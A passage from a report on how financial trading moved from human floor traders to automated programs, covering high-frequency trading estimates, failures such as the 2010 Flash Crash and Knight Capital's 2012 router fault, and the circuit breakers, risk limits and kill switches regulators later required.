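This is one episode, and some of the evidence is indirect. Liffe's records did not give reliable trade sizes, so Pirrong had to simulate them to estimate how far trades moved the price. The jump in market share coincided with the fee cut, which suggests a link, but other changes were under way. Pirrong also expects such switches to be rare. When Eurex later tried to take US Treasury futures from the Chicago Board of Trade, the Chicago exchange cut its fees in advance, and Eurex won only a trivial share in its first months.

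Even so, the case supports the argument that competition can remove people who are doing the job well. London's floor traders lost the business to an electronic exchange while their own market was still about as good by the usual measures. People could still decide every order themselves on the electronic exchange.

### From the Chicago pits to automated orders

In February 2015, CME Group announced that it would close most of its futures pits in Chicago and New York by 2 July. Open outcry had fallen to 1 per cent of CME's futures volume. Most of the options pits were to stay open because options still traded actively both on the floor and on screen. The pit for S&P 500 futures also stayed open because the options traders beside it used it to trade the underlying contract.

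Haynes and Roberts, who worked at the CFTC, measured the second change, from people deciding orders to programs doing so. They used CME's transaction records to divide volume into automated orders, orders that people entered on the electronic system, and trades made in a pit or negotiated privately. Each period in the table runs from November to October.

| Futures | Automated, 2014–16 | Automated, 2016–18 | Entered by people, 2016–18 | Off the electronic system, 2016–18 |
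|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign exchange | 82.7% | 84.4% | 14.4% | 1.2% |
| Share indices | 71.6% | 73.7% | 25.1% | 1.2% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% | 25.3% | 3.5% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% | 29.4% | 3.0% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% | 26.7% | 6.8% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% | 41.3% | 3.2% |
| Dairy only | 14.6% | 22.9% | 75.9% | 1.1% |
| Electricity only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The pits had almost disappeared, but people still entered a quarter or more of the orders in most of these groups. In one large market, futures on the Nasdaq 100 share index, trading became more manual between the two periods, even as volume rose from 134 million to 176 million contracts.

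### How much trading is high-frequency

Estimates of high-frequency trading, the fastest kind of algorithmic trading, vary widely, partly because the term has no precise legal definition in the United States (Congressional Research Service, *High-Frequency Trading*, 2014). The research firm Tabb Group put it at 61 per cent of US share volume in 2009 and 51 per cent in 2012, according to WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself*, which adds that another newspaper had given 70 per cent within a day of the 51 per cent figure. Another WatersTechnology article gives just over half for US shares and 24 to 43 per cent for Europe.

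The best recent estimate comes from *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026). Public trading records do not identify high-frequency firms, but Nasdaq had labelled them in a data set covering 120 stocks. Ibikunle and colleagues used the 2009 part of this data to train a model that predicts these firms' share of trading from 24 public measures, such as the number of trades and the size of the offers in the order book. They then applied it to 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023.

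On average, high-frequency firms accepted someone else's offer in about 32 per cent of a stock's daily volume and had their own offer accepted in about 21 per cent. Trades between two such firms count in both figures, so the share of volume with a high-frequency firm on at least one side is between about a third and a half. These averages weight all stocks equally, but high-frequency firms prefer busy stocks, so their share of the whole market's volume is probably higher.

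The main weakness is that the model was trained on 2009 data, and high-frequency firms may have changed how they trade since then. Ibikunle and colleagues tested this in Paris, where a regulator labelled the firms until 2017. A model trained on the 2009 Paris data predicted the firms' activity as well in 2017 as in 2010. But it explained less than 1 per cent of the variation once the researchers removed daily shocks common to all stocks and stable differences between stocks. The estimates are therefore better evidence of typical levels of high-frequency trading than of daily changes in it.

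None of these sources shows high-frequency trading taking over the rest of the market. Tabb's figures show that it peaked around 2009, and WatersTechnology suggests that the cost of fast equipment drove some firms out.

The distinction between making offers and accepting them also helps explain why studies disagree about whether fast trading is harmful. Ibikunle and colleagues find that gaps between buying and selling prices tend to be narrower when high-frequency traders do more market making, and wider when they accept more of others' offers. They treat these findings as associations that depend on strong assumptions, not as firm evidence of cause.

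### What slowed automation down

The markets that automated late differ from the stock market. A share in a company is the same whoever sells it, and thousands of people may trade it every day. The same company can have dozens of bonds with different terms, many of which seldom change hands. In CME's data, 36 electricity contracts together made up only 0.2 per cent of volume, and people negotiated all of those trades off the electronic system.

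The share of trading done by machines can vary widely even within one exchange. In 2016–18, programs entered 77 per cent of the volume in ordinary S&P 500 futures orders but only 32 per cent in spread orders, in which a trader buys one contract and sells a related one as a package.

Bonds lagged well behind shares. Roisman (2020), then a commissioner at the SEC, said that alternative trading systems (electronic venues other than exchanges) handled about 57 per cent of US Treasury trading in the second half of 2019. Treasuries are among the most standardised bonds. Electronic trading in corporate bonds was difficult even to measure, and in 2020 a subcommittee of the SEC's *Fixed Income Market Structure Advisory Committee* was still voting on a recommendation for how the market should report its volume.

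Large orders also kept people involved. An investor who shows the market an order for a million shares may move the price before the order is complete, so institutions often had a broker negotiate privately. According to the SEC Historical Society, some institutions later split large orders into small ones that suited electronic markets. A company could similarly adapt tasks that today's AI agents handle badly to suit the agents.

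Complexity protected pit trading less than it first seemed to. In May 1998, while Liffe was losing trade in Bund futures, its spokesperson said that no electronic platform could reproduce pit trading in its more complex short-term interest rate contracts. *Liffe still losing ground to rival* (Verity, 1998) reported that volume in those contracts had risen by 58 per cent, which gave the claim some support. Yet Liffe was soon planning an electronic system, according to The Independent. Twenty years later, more than 96 per cent of the volume in CME's interest rate futures was electronic.

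Established firms could delay the switch to machines if they controlled the market's rules. Richard Grasso, the NYSE's chief executive, supported the specialists until he left in 2003, and the exchange kept its tight limits on automatic execution until 2006. In the Bund market, the powerful German banks sped up the switch because they owned the electronic exchange and gained from its success.

This history partly supports the view that institutions set the pace of automation. The NYSE's floor still handled about 70 per cent of the exchange's volume roughly 15 years after electronic delivery began. But this slow adoption was a poor guide to what came next. A projection based on the floor's rate of decline in the 1990s would have overestimated its share in 2007, putting it at more than a third of the volume.

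### What happened to traders' jobs

Good figures on jobs are scarce. About 1,500 people worked on the NYSE floor in 2010, down from 3,000 a decade earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges*. The floor's share of the exchange's volume fell by more than four-fifths between 1999 and 2007, so jobs disappeared more slowly than market share. The remaining brokers entered trades into electronic handsets and monitored their progress.

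These numbers don't show where the other 1,500 went, or how many programmers and risk managers trading firms hired. CME Group said in 2015 that it would try to find booths for pit traders who wanted to trade electronically, but did not say how many would need them.

The New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of the pandemic, and its owner's share of US equity trading dropped by 4 percentage points from the previous trading day. But the owner's average share in April was only 1.4 points below its January level, according to *NYSE Goes All Electronic*, a report by the securities industry trade association SIFMA. SIFMA estimated that "human touch" applied to about 1 to 2 per cent of equity trading. That is well below the 8 per cent of volume not traded by algorithms in 2019, perhaps because SIFMA did not count people who only typed an order into a screen.

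### Why market share is a poor measure of supervision

People may still supervise trading even when a high share of it is automated. Orders that a trader must approve can still count as algorithmic, as they do for ESMA, so the 92 per cent of US share volume traded by algorithms could include orders that a person checked. Trading by hand does not guarantee good supervision either. By 2003, the NYSE's specialists were under investigation over their own trading.

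By 2008, high-frequency traders were completing trades in three to seven milliseconds, according to the SEC Historical Society. At that pace, supervision depends heavily on limits set in advance.

The Hybrid market had limits of this kind. When a stock's price moved quickly outside a set range, the NYSE suspended automatic execution and returned the stock to the specialist's auction. Just after the reform, automatic execution was available 98.9 per cent of the time. In February 2007 the exchange loosened these ranges. The floor's share of volume cannot show whether the new ranges still gave people time to act.

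## Case reports: trading failures that moved faster than people

Investigations of past failures reveal more than automated trading's market share does about whether people can stop a machine that goes wrong. The official records of the 2010 Flash Crash and Knight Capital's runaway order system in 2012 are detailed enough to show how fast the harm happened, who noticed it, what ended it and how much of it people could undo.

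### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Investors in US markets were already nervous that day because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only on CME's electronic system. A Reuters report carried by NBC 5 identified the seller as Waddell & Reed.

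The firm used a program with a target selling rate of 9 per cent of the market's volume over the previous minute. According to the joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, the program ignored price and time. The firm had made a similar sale earlier, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

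Tying the program's selling pace to trading volume created a feedback loop. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency firms then trade the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000 a minute, the program tries to sell 3,600, even though no new buyer has arrived.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found this kind of "hot potato" trading in exchange records for more than 15,000 accounts. In the 13 minutes after 2:32, investors who were mainly selling that day sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, about 15 times the usual figure. Investors who were mainly buying took only about 50,000. The 16 accounts classed as high-frequency did almost a third of the day's trading but rarely held more than 3,000 contracts, so they resold what they bought and competed with the original sellers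 for the remaining buyers.

Those buyers were disappearing. By 2:45, offers to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had dropped to a quarter of their morning level, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The joint report put offers to buy the E-mini at less than 1 per cent of their morning level. With so few buyers left, small sales moved the price a lot. The E-mini had fallen about 5 per cent in 13 minutes. It then lost another 12.75 points, or about 1.2 per cent, in roughly half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts, according to CME Group's account.

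An automatic rule ended the fall at 2:45:28. CME's system stopped matching orders for five seconds because the next trade would have moved the price by more than 6 points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The price started to climb within seconds of the restart, and by 3:06 it was almost back to its 2:32 level.

CME Group (2010) credited the pause and urged regulators to require similar ones in other markets. The timing supports this view, though we cannot tell from one episode what would have happened without the pause. Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it kept selling and sold the other 40,000 in the next few minutes, while the price was rising. This suggests that the shortage of buyers mattered as much as the size of the order.

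The five-second pause was an advance limit, as defined earlier, and nobody at the exchange decided to halt trading. Five seconds is too short for a firm to work out what is happening, so most of the orders that arrived during the pause probably came from programs.

Individual shares had no trading pause that applied on every exchange. The New York Stock Exchange suspended automatic execution in some stocks, using the price ranges it had introduced with its Hybrid market. But this gave little protection, because orders moved to other exchanges, where there could be even fewer buyers. According to CME Group's review of the incident, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had turned upwards.

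People undid some of the damage afterwards. Nasdaq announced it would cancel trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from the market, and the joint report counted over 20,000 such trades across all exchanges. The threshold produced arbitrary results. An investor who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while one who sold at $17 bore the loss.

### The dispute over the cause

The joint report treated the large sale as the trigger. During their investigation, the regulators had singled out a firm that sold but did not buy between 2:32 and 2:51 p.m., according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. By Kirilenko and colleagues' figures, the sale's 75,000 contracts were less than 2 per cent of the day's E-mini volume. But this is compatible with the official account, because a program that aims for 9 per cent of volume can strongly affect the market for 20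 minutes and still make up a small share of the day's trading.

Many professionals doubted that one order could have caused the crash. At a conference described in WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain*, they blamed high-frequency traders who stopped trading, brokers who passed on orders they normally filled themselves, and small investors whose standing instructions to sell took effect at the same time. The finance professor James Angel told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that bad market data had made the crash worse. Bart Chilton, one of the CFTC's own commissioners, concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

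Kirilenko and colleagues agree with the official report that high-frequency trading did not start the crash but made it worse. They add that high-frequency firms traded that afternoon much as they had on the three previous days. Their agreement with the report is weaker support than it looks, because all four researchers had ties to the CFTC. They also classified accounts as high-frequency traders only if they kept their holdings small, so the finding that these traders held few contracts follows partly from their definition.

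In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the 2010 flash crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing deceptive orders, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed. Regulators had taken nearly five months to publish an explanation of a fall that lasted minutes, and their report did not mention him.

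### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The broker Knight Capital handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces its failure to code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's automated router split customers' orders into smaller pieces and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete.

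In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

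Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them as they came in.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for purchases and sales that it had already completed. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell.

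Senior staff saw the problem at the opening, when large positions appeared in an account meant for unmatched trades. But the account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the large ones came from. The monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings, did not show the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

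The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If positions and losses grew at an even pace, the positions passed $2 million within the first second. An automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, with a loss of roughly $7 million. Knight already used automatic shutdowns like this for some strategies elsewhere in the firm.

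The damage was mostly permanent. The Trade reported that the New York exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six. Knight Capital Group (2012) announced the next day that it had sold its whole position at a loss of about $440 million, a figure it later raised to $461.1 million. Five days after the failure, the firm took $400 million from outside investors, saying it might otherwise have been unable to keep operating (Knight Capital Group, 2012). Knight merged with a rival within a year.

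Other investors were better protected than Knight. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said in a statement reported by the law firm CMS (2012) that circuit breakers introduced for individual stocks after the Flash Crash had helped to contain the effects. The breakers could not protect Knight from its own router's orders, because most of the stocks did not move far enough to trigger a halt.

Unlike the final plunge of the Flash Crash, Knight's loss resulted mainly from a failure of attention and understanding. Staff had 89 minutes of warnings before any money was at risk. If the loss built up evenly after the market opened, disconnecting the router within five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. Staff could have done this without finding the fault, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Speed mattered because each minute of delay cost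 the firm about $10 million.

### Other failures, from 1987 to 2025

The crash of 19 October 1987 shows that an automated strategy can do great harm at human speed. Under portfolio insurance, a fund used a computer model to decide when to sell index futures as share prices fell, to limit its losses. This could work for one fund, but when many used similar models, each round of selling pushed prices down and triggered more. The Brady report, the US government's investigation, found that such funds sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares that day. The Dow Jones index of large US companies lost more than a fifth of its value. Traders shouted many of these orders across a pit in Chicago, so people had hours to react, but no single firm had the power or a clear reason to stop the selling.

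On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded, all between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. This was a very large move for that market without major news. Nobody halted trading, and the market recovered before anyone understood what had happened. Five US agencies later studied the trading records and found no single cause.

On 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9 per cent against the dollar in early Asian trading, most of it in less than a minute, and soon regained much of the loss. A committee of central banks, reporting through the Bank for International Settlements, considered the time of day an important factor because few experienced traders were at work. It also thought that an automatic pause in sterling futures might have worsened the fall, because some banks' programs used the futures price as a guide and stopped making offers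 when it disappeared. The kind of pause that helped in the Flash Crash may therefore have done harm in a market spread over many venues.

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but, through a typing error, created one worth $444 billion. According to the British regulators who later fined the bank £61.6 million, its systems blocked $255 billion and sent the other $189 billion to a program to be sold over the day. The trader had received 711 warnings in a pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines, and could dismiss them all at once. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order about a quarter of an hour later. Although the trader had approved the order, hard limits in the bank's systems prevented more of the damage than this human approval step did.

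The largest recent case involved cryptocurrencies, whose prices fell sharply on 10 October 2025 after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. Many traders had borrowed to increase their bets, and exchanges automatically close such positions when the trader's deposit no longer covers the losses. Each forced sale can lower the price and trigger others. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions closed within a day. The exchanges' programs were working as designed, so a kill switch for faulty software would not have helped. An exchange that suspended forced sales would have had to bear the losses itself if prices kept falling.

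The times in the table are approximate. Both "time to harm" and "time to stop" start when the abnormal trading began, and "time to stop" ends when the trading or the price movement ended.

| Event | Time to harm | Time to stop | What stopped it | Loss | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share crash, October 1987 | Hours | One trading day | Markets closed for the night | Dow down more than a fifth | Trades stood, and prices took about two years to recover |
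| Flash Crash, May 2010 | 13 minutes, with a final plunge in half a second | 13 minutes for the E-mini, longer for some shares | Automatic five-second pause in the E-mini | Nearly $1 trillion of market value, briefly | Most prices recovered within half an hour, and exchanges cancelled the most extreme share trades |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Seconds after the opening, 89 minutes after the first warning | 45 minutes | Staff stopped the router | Over $460 million | Exchange cancelled trades in six stocks |
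| US government bonds, October 2014 | Minutes | 12 minutes | Price reversed without a halt | No official total | Price mostly recovered, trades stood |
| Sterling, October 2016 | Under a minute | Minutes | Buyers returned | No official total | Price mostly recovered |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | Minutes | About 15 minutes | Trader cancelled the order | About $48 million, plus fines | Trades stood |
| Cryptocurrencies, October 2025 | Minutes | Hours | Prices steadied after the forced sales | Over $19 billion of positions closed, which is more than the money lost | Mostly final, with some compensation |

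Staff at Knight and Citigroup could each have stopped their own firm's failure, but both firms had warnings that nobody acted on in time. In the market-wide cases, nobody controlled all the programs involved, so faster or more attentive staff at one firm would have made little difference. Any protection had to come from rules that covered the whole market.

### Price jumps too fast for anyone to stop

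Much smaller failures are common. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 sudden jumps in US share prices from 2006 to 2011, or a dozen or more per trading day across the market. In each jump, a price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds. Some jumps lasted only 25 thousandths of a second.

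Johnson and colleagues argue that trading changes character at about the limit of human reactions. Even a chess grandmaster needs around 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. They found about ten times as many price jumps lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as jumps lasting 900 to 1,000. The sizes of jumps longer than a second fitted a power law, meaning that a move twice as large is always rarer by the same factor. When they included shorter jumps, this pattern broke down at about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 for rises. They interpret the breakdown as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

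To explain the shift, they use a model in which traders choose strategies by looking at the last *m* price movements, each either up or down. The important quantity is the number of possible strategies per trader:

η = 2^(m+1) ÷ N

Here N is the number of traders. If 100 traders each look at the last nine movements, there are 1,024 strategies, so η is about 10 and traders rarely crowd into the same one. Very fast programs have to be simple. If they look at only three movements, there are only 16 strategies for 100 traders, and η falls to 0.16. Large groups then buy or sell together by accident. In this crowded state, the typical price swing grows in proportion to the number of traders, rather than roughly with its square root. With 100 times as many traders, swings would be 100 times larger instead of about ten times larger.

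The model fits the pattern, but the data do not identify who was trading. Johnson and colleagues say that deciding between explanations may require records of who traded. They also suggest a link between these jumps and the financial crisis, because the ten stocks with the most jumps were all financial companies. This is weak evidence, since bank shares were unusually volatile in those years for other reasons.

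Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame the market's rules instead. Regulation NMS protects only the best price on each exchange. Traders can use an "intermarket sweep order", which an exchange fills at once without checking prices elsewhere, because the trader takes responsibility for honouring better ones. A large sweep order can be filled at worse and worse prices on one exchange while other exchanges still have reasonable offers behind their best prices. On this view, changing the rules could prevent many of the price jumps without slowing automated trading.

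*Ultrafast Extreme Events*, by Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, studied later years using nearly the same definition. In 100 heavily traded US stocks, it found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The increase does not show that markets were steadily getting worse, because 492 of the 2021 jumps happened on a single day in January, during a wave of speculative buying, and 444 of those were in American Airlines shares. Without that day, the 2021 total would be 969.

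Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the price jumps is a momentary shortage of offers. Gaps between buying and selling prices widened before the jumps began, and the largest price changes tended to come with small trading volumes. Most jumps happened just after the main session opened or closed, when traders cancel many orders. An earlier study by the group found that 60 per cent of the jumps in 2007 and 2008 were each set off by a single large order. Because a person can place such an order or cancel an offer, Henrichs and colleagues argue that it does not matter whether people or machines are trading.

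This weakens the claim that machines caused the jumps but does not refute it, because the researchers had no records of who traded, could not see the full order book, and compared only years in which programs already did much of the trading. Whatever the cause, nobody can step in during a jump that lasts less than a second. Each jump does limited harm. For example, an investor who sells $10,000 of shares after a 0.8 per cent fall loses $80. But prices often stayed near their new level at first, and Henrichs and colleagues found that the next 50 to 100 trades usually determined whether they would recover.

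### What selected disasters leave out

Well-known failures cannot show how often supervision works. When a limit blocks a mistaken order, or a trader notices a fault and stops a program within seconds, there is usually no public loss or investigation. We know that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of a mistaken order only because the rest of it got through. Knight's router handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares, mostly without incident, but it is on record because of a failure that lasted 45 minutes one morning.

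Some successes are public, such as the four times in March 2020 when circuit breakers halted the entire US stock market as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed after each halt, and the exchanges later studied the halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The market fell because of alarming news, not faulty software, so these halts are weak evidence of how well the same rules would contain a runaway program.

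Official accounts are also written for particular purposes. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), written from the viewpoint of an engineer who runs large websites, objects to treating the SEC's order as a full explanation of the accident. The SEC had to establish that Knight broke a rule, and its order says that a simple double-check could have prevented the failure. That is easy to see afterwards, but it does not explain why the missing check seemed acceptable to competent people at the time, or how many other firms worked the same way and were lucky.

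Knight's history suggests how a firm can mistake luck for good supervision. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, and ten months later its router sent them.

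## Rules and interviews: what supervision of trading became

People at automated trading firms now approve trading programs, set limits on their trading, watch the results and investigate anything that looks wrong. Regulators require much of this work. Few people still approve individual orders, so whether people have lost oversight of trading or only moved it depends on how well the new tasks make up for not examining each order.

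### The path of one order

Suppose a London firm's program for trading US shares buys 500 shares in a large company at about $40 each. The trade may be complete within a thousandth of a second, but people will have spent weeks or months preparing the program.

The British FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money prepare their programs for live trading. The firms first ran the programs in simulated markets, using invented emergencies, past periods of stress or both. Many required several departments to approve a program before it could trade. They then let it make small pilot trades, which staff examined closely. Many repeated the whole review when an established program entered a new market.

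Once a trading program is live, nobody approves its individual orders. EU rules, which Britain kept when it left the EU, require the firm's system to check each order's price, value and size, and the number of messages the program is sending. The system blocks any order that fails, and staff can release it only in exceptional cases and with the risk department's agreement. In the US, the broker that passes the order on must run its own checks. The exchange then applies a price band, so if a share has averaged $40 over the past five minutes, the exchange usually won't let it trade below $38 or above $42.

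If a fault made the program offer $45, any of these three checks could stop the trade. But a price check would not catch a program that bought 500 shares at a fair price 10,000 times. That would cost $200 million, and the firm would need a limit on its total position, spending or number of orders to stop it.

Staff watch positions and losses while the program runs, and EU rules require their monitoring system to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Knight Capital's router would have made about 7,500 trades in that time. The Senior Supervisors Group (2015), an international forum of banking regulators, warned that a firm's exposure can grow during the day as fast as its programs trade.

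Afterwards, the firm's surveillance software searches the day's trading for signs of manipulation, and compliance staff investigate what it flags. US brokers send the order's history to a national audit trail by 8 a.m. on the next trading day.

| Stage | Time | Where a person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and approval | Weeks or months before | Staff design the tests, read the results and approve the program |
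| Decision to trade | Microseconds to milliseconds | Nowhere |
| Checks by the firm and its broker | Microseconds | Staff set the limits beforehand and may release a blocked order |
| Exchange's price band | Microseconds, or minutes if trading pauses | Traders can reconsider during a pause |
| Live monitoring | Seconds to minutes | Traders and risk staff adjust or stop the program |
| Surveillance | Hours to months after | Compliance staff and regulators investigate alerts |

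People do most of their work at the start and end of this process. In the middle, when the money is committed, they intervene only in exceptional cases.

### The rules and how long they took

The oldest of these controls is the market-wide circuit breaker, which US exchanges adopted in October 1988, a year after the market crashed. It did not trigger during the Flash Crash of May 2010, because the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent and the lowest threshold was 10 per cent. Under rules in force since April 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. A 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day.

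The Market Access Rule deals with faults at a single firm. Some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without checking them first. The research firm Aite Group estimated in 2009 that this "naked access" accounted for 38 per cent of US share trading. In January 2010, before the Flash Crash, the SEC proposed to ban it, and the rule's main requirements took effect in July 2011. Brokers must now block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that look like mistakes, and their chief executives must certify the controls every year.

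Making such checks compulsory eases the competitive pressure to skip them. In a model by Bouvard and Lee (2019), risk checks slow firms that are racing for the same trades, so each firm is tempted to put speed first. A rule that slows every firm equally removes part of that temptation. The Market Access Rule did not prevent the failure of Knight's router, though it had applied to the firm for more than a year. The SEC's case against Knight was the first it brought under the rule.

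Five weeks after the Flash Crash, exchanges began to pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. A single mistaken trade could trigger a pause, so in April 2013 they began replacing these pauses with "limit up-limit down" price bands, which prevent trades at extreme prices. If the market stays at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes on every US exchange. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash was too short for a trader to look for news, call the exchange and decide whether to carry on, but five minutes is long enough.

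The bands have drawbacks too. On 24 August 2015 they caused nearly 1,300 trading pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of other securities. Traders then struggled to price funds whose holdings had stopped trading.

Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) requires exchanges, clearing houses and some other large trading venues to test their systems, keep backups and report serious faults to the SEC. The SEC adopted it in November 2014, after several exchange breakdowns, and firms had to comply a year later. It does not cover brokers such as Knight. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but dropped the proposal in June 2025.

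The slowest project was the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of every order in US shares and options from its creation to its execution or cancellation. The SEC proposed it three weeks after the Flash Crash, while its staff were piecing events together from incompatible records. It ordered the exchanges to build the trail in 2012 and approved their plan in 2016. The exchanges missed their first deadline, in November 2017, and later replaced the main contractor. Brokers began to report orders in June 2020, and the details needed to link orders to customers followed in 2022. Since 2013 the SEC had used MIDAS, a system supplied by a high-frequency trading firm, but it recorded only what the exchanges published and did not show who had sent each order.

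Europe's main rules are in the MiFID II directive, which took effect in January 2018. It requires firms to test and monitor their algorithms and to set trading limits. The detailed standards also require a kill switch that can cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. The switch cannot undo completed trades, so the firm still owns whatever its program has bought.

Germany acted sooner, with a 2013 High-Frequency Trading Act that made firms label each order with the algorithm that produced it. In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, Min and Borch (2022) cite research which found that this requirement gave compliance officers more authority inside trading firms. They are less confident about MiFID II, which demands "suitable" controls and "appropriate" testing without defining either term. They argue that a firm could comply on paper and do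 little for market stability.

| Control | What prompted it | In force | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breakers | Crash of October 1987 | October 1988 | 1 year |
| Pauses in single shares | Flash Crash, May 2010 | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Market Access Rule | Naked access, widespread by 2009 | July 2011 | About 2 years |
| Limit up-limit down bands | Flash Crash | April 2013 | Nearly 3 years |
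| Regulation SCI | Data delays in the Flash Crash and later exchange failures | November 2015 | 5½ years from the Flash Crash |
| MiFID II rules on algorithms | Spread of high-frequency trading and the Flash Crash | January 2018 | More than 7½ years |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Flash Crash | June 2020 for brokers' first reports | 10 years |

High-frequency trading reached its peak share of the US market around 2009, by Tabb Group's estimates, and every rule in the table except the first came after that. The lags depend on the starting point chosen, and firms had their own controls in the meantime. European regulators also issued guidelines on automated trading in 2012. Exchanges could add a pause in weeks because they controlled the computers that matched orders. The audit trail took a decade because every exchange and broker had to report in a common format and the exchanges had to agree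 on who would build and pay for it.

Regulators dropped or delayed some of their plans. In June 2014 the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, announced work on a rule against disruptive short-term trading and on registering high-frequency firms that had avoided registration, according to the Congressional Research Service. The SEC never proposed the trading rule, and it took until 2023 to narrow an exemption that had let some of these firms stay outside the industry's self-regulatory body. The CFTC proposed detailed rules for automated futures trading in 2015 and abandoned them in 2020 in favor of a short set of principles.

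### How traders watch their programs

The rules describe what firms must have in place, and interviews give a better idea of how people use it. *Structured interviews of computer-based traders* (Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra, 2012) is based on interviews that three sociologists held with 14 senior people in the industry in late 2011. One called his firm's traders "anti-traders" because the program did the trading and their job was to wind down its positions when the market behaved strangely or a system failed. At other firms, traders also adjusted the weight a program gave each input.

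The usual reasons for stopping a program were late data, a technical failure or a market that no longer resembled the one the model was built for. Sometimes the program left the market automatically. One interviewee's model sold its holdings when prices moved 2 or 3 per cent, because its forecasts became unreliable then.

Traders relied on each other to work out what was happening. One firm dealt with failures at exchanges or other outside parties several times a month. Staff telephoned exchanges and followed chat messages from traders elsewhere. When the operator of one trading venue rang its members about a data problem, one member discovered that someone had accidentally switched off one of the member's own automatic limits in every market, and nobody had noticed.

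The researchers approached more than 60 people, and these 14 agreed to take part. Some were too confident. One said a flash crash could not happen in Europe because exchanges there would pause trading, but in May 2022 a mistaken order by Citigroup caused a sudden fall in European shares, with the sharpest drops in the Nordic markets.

### Thirty minutes to press the kill switch

The most detailed account of an intervention comes from Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that trades futures with machine learning. Min and Borch visited the firm three times and read its incident reports. Their wider research team held 189 interviews across the industry.

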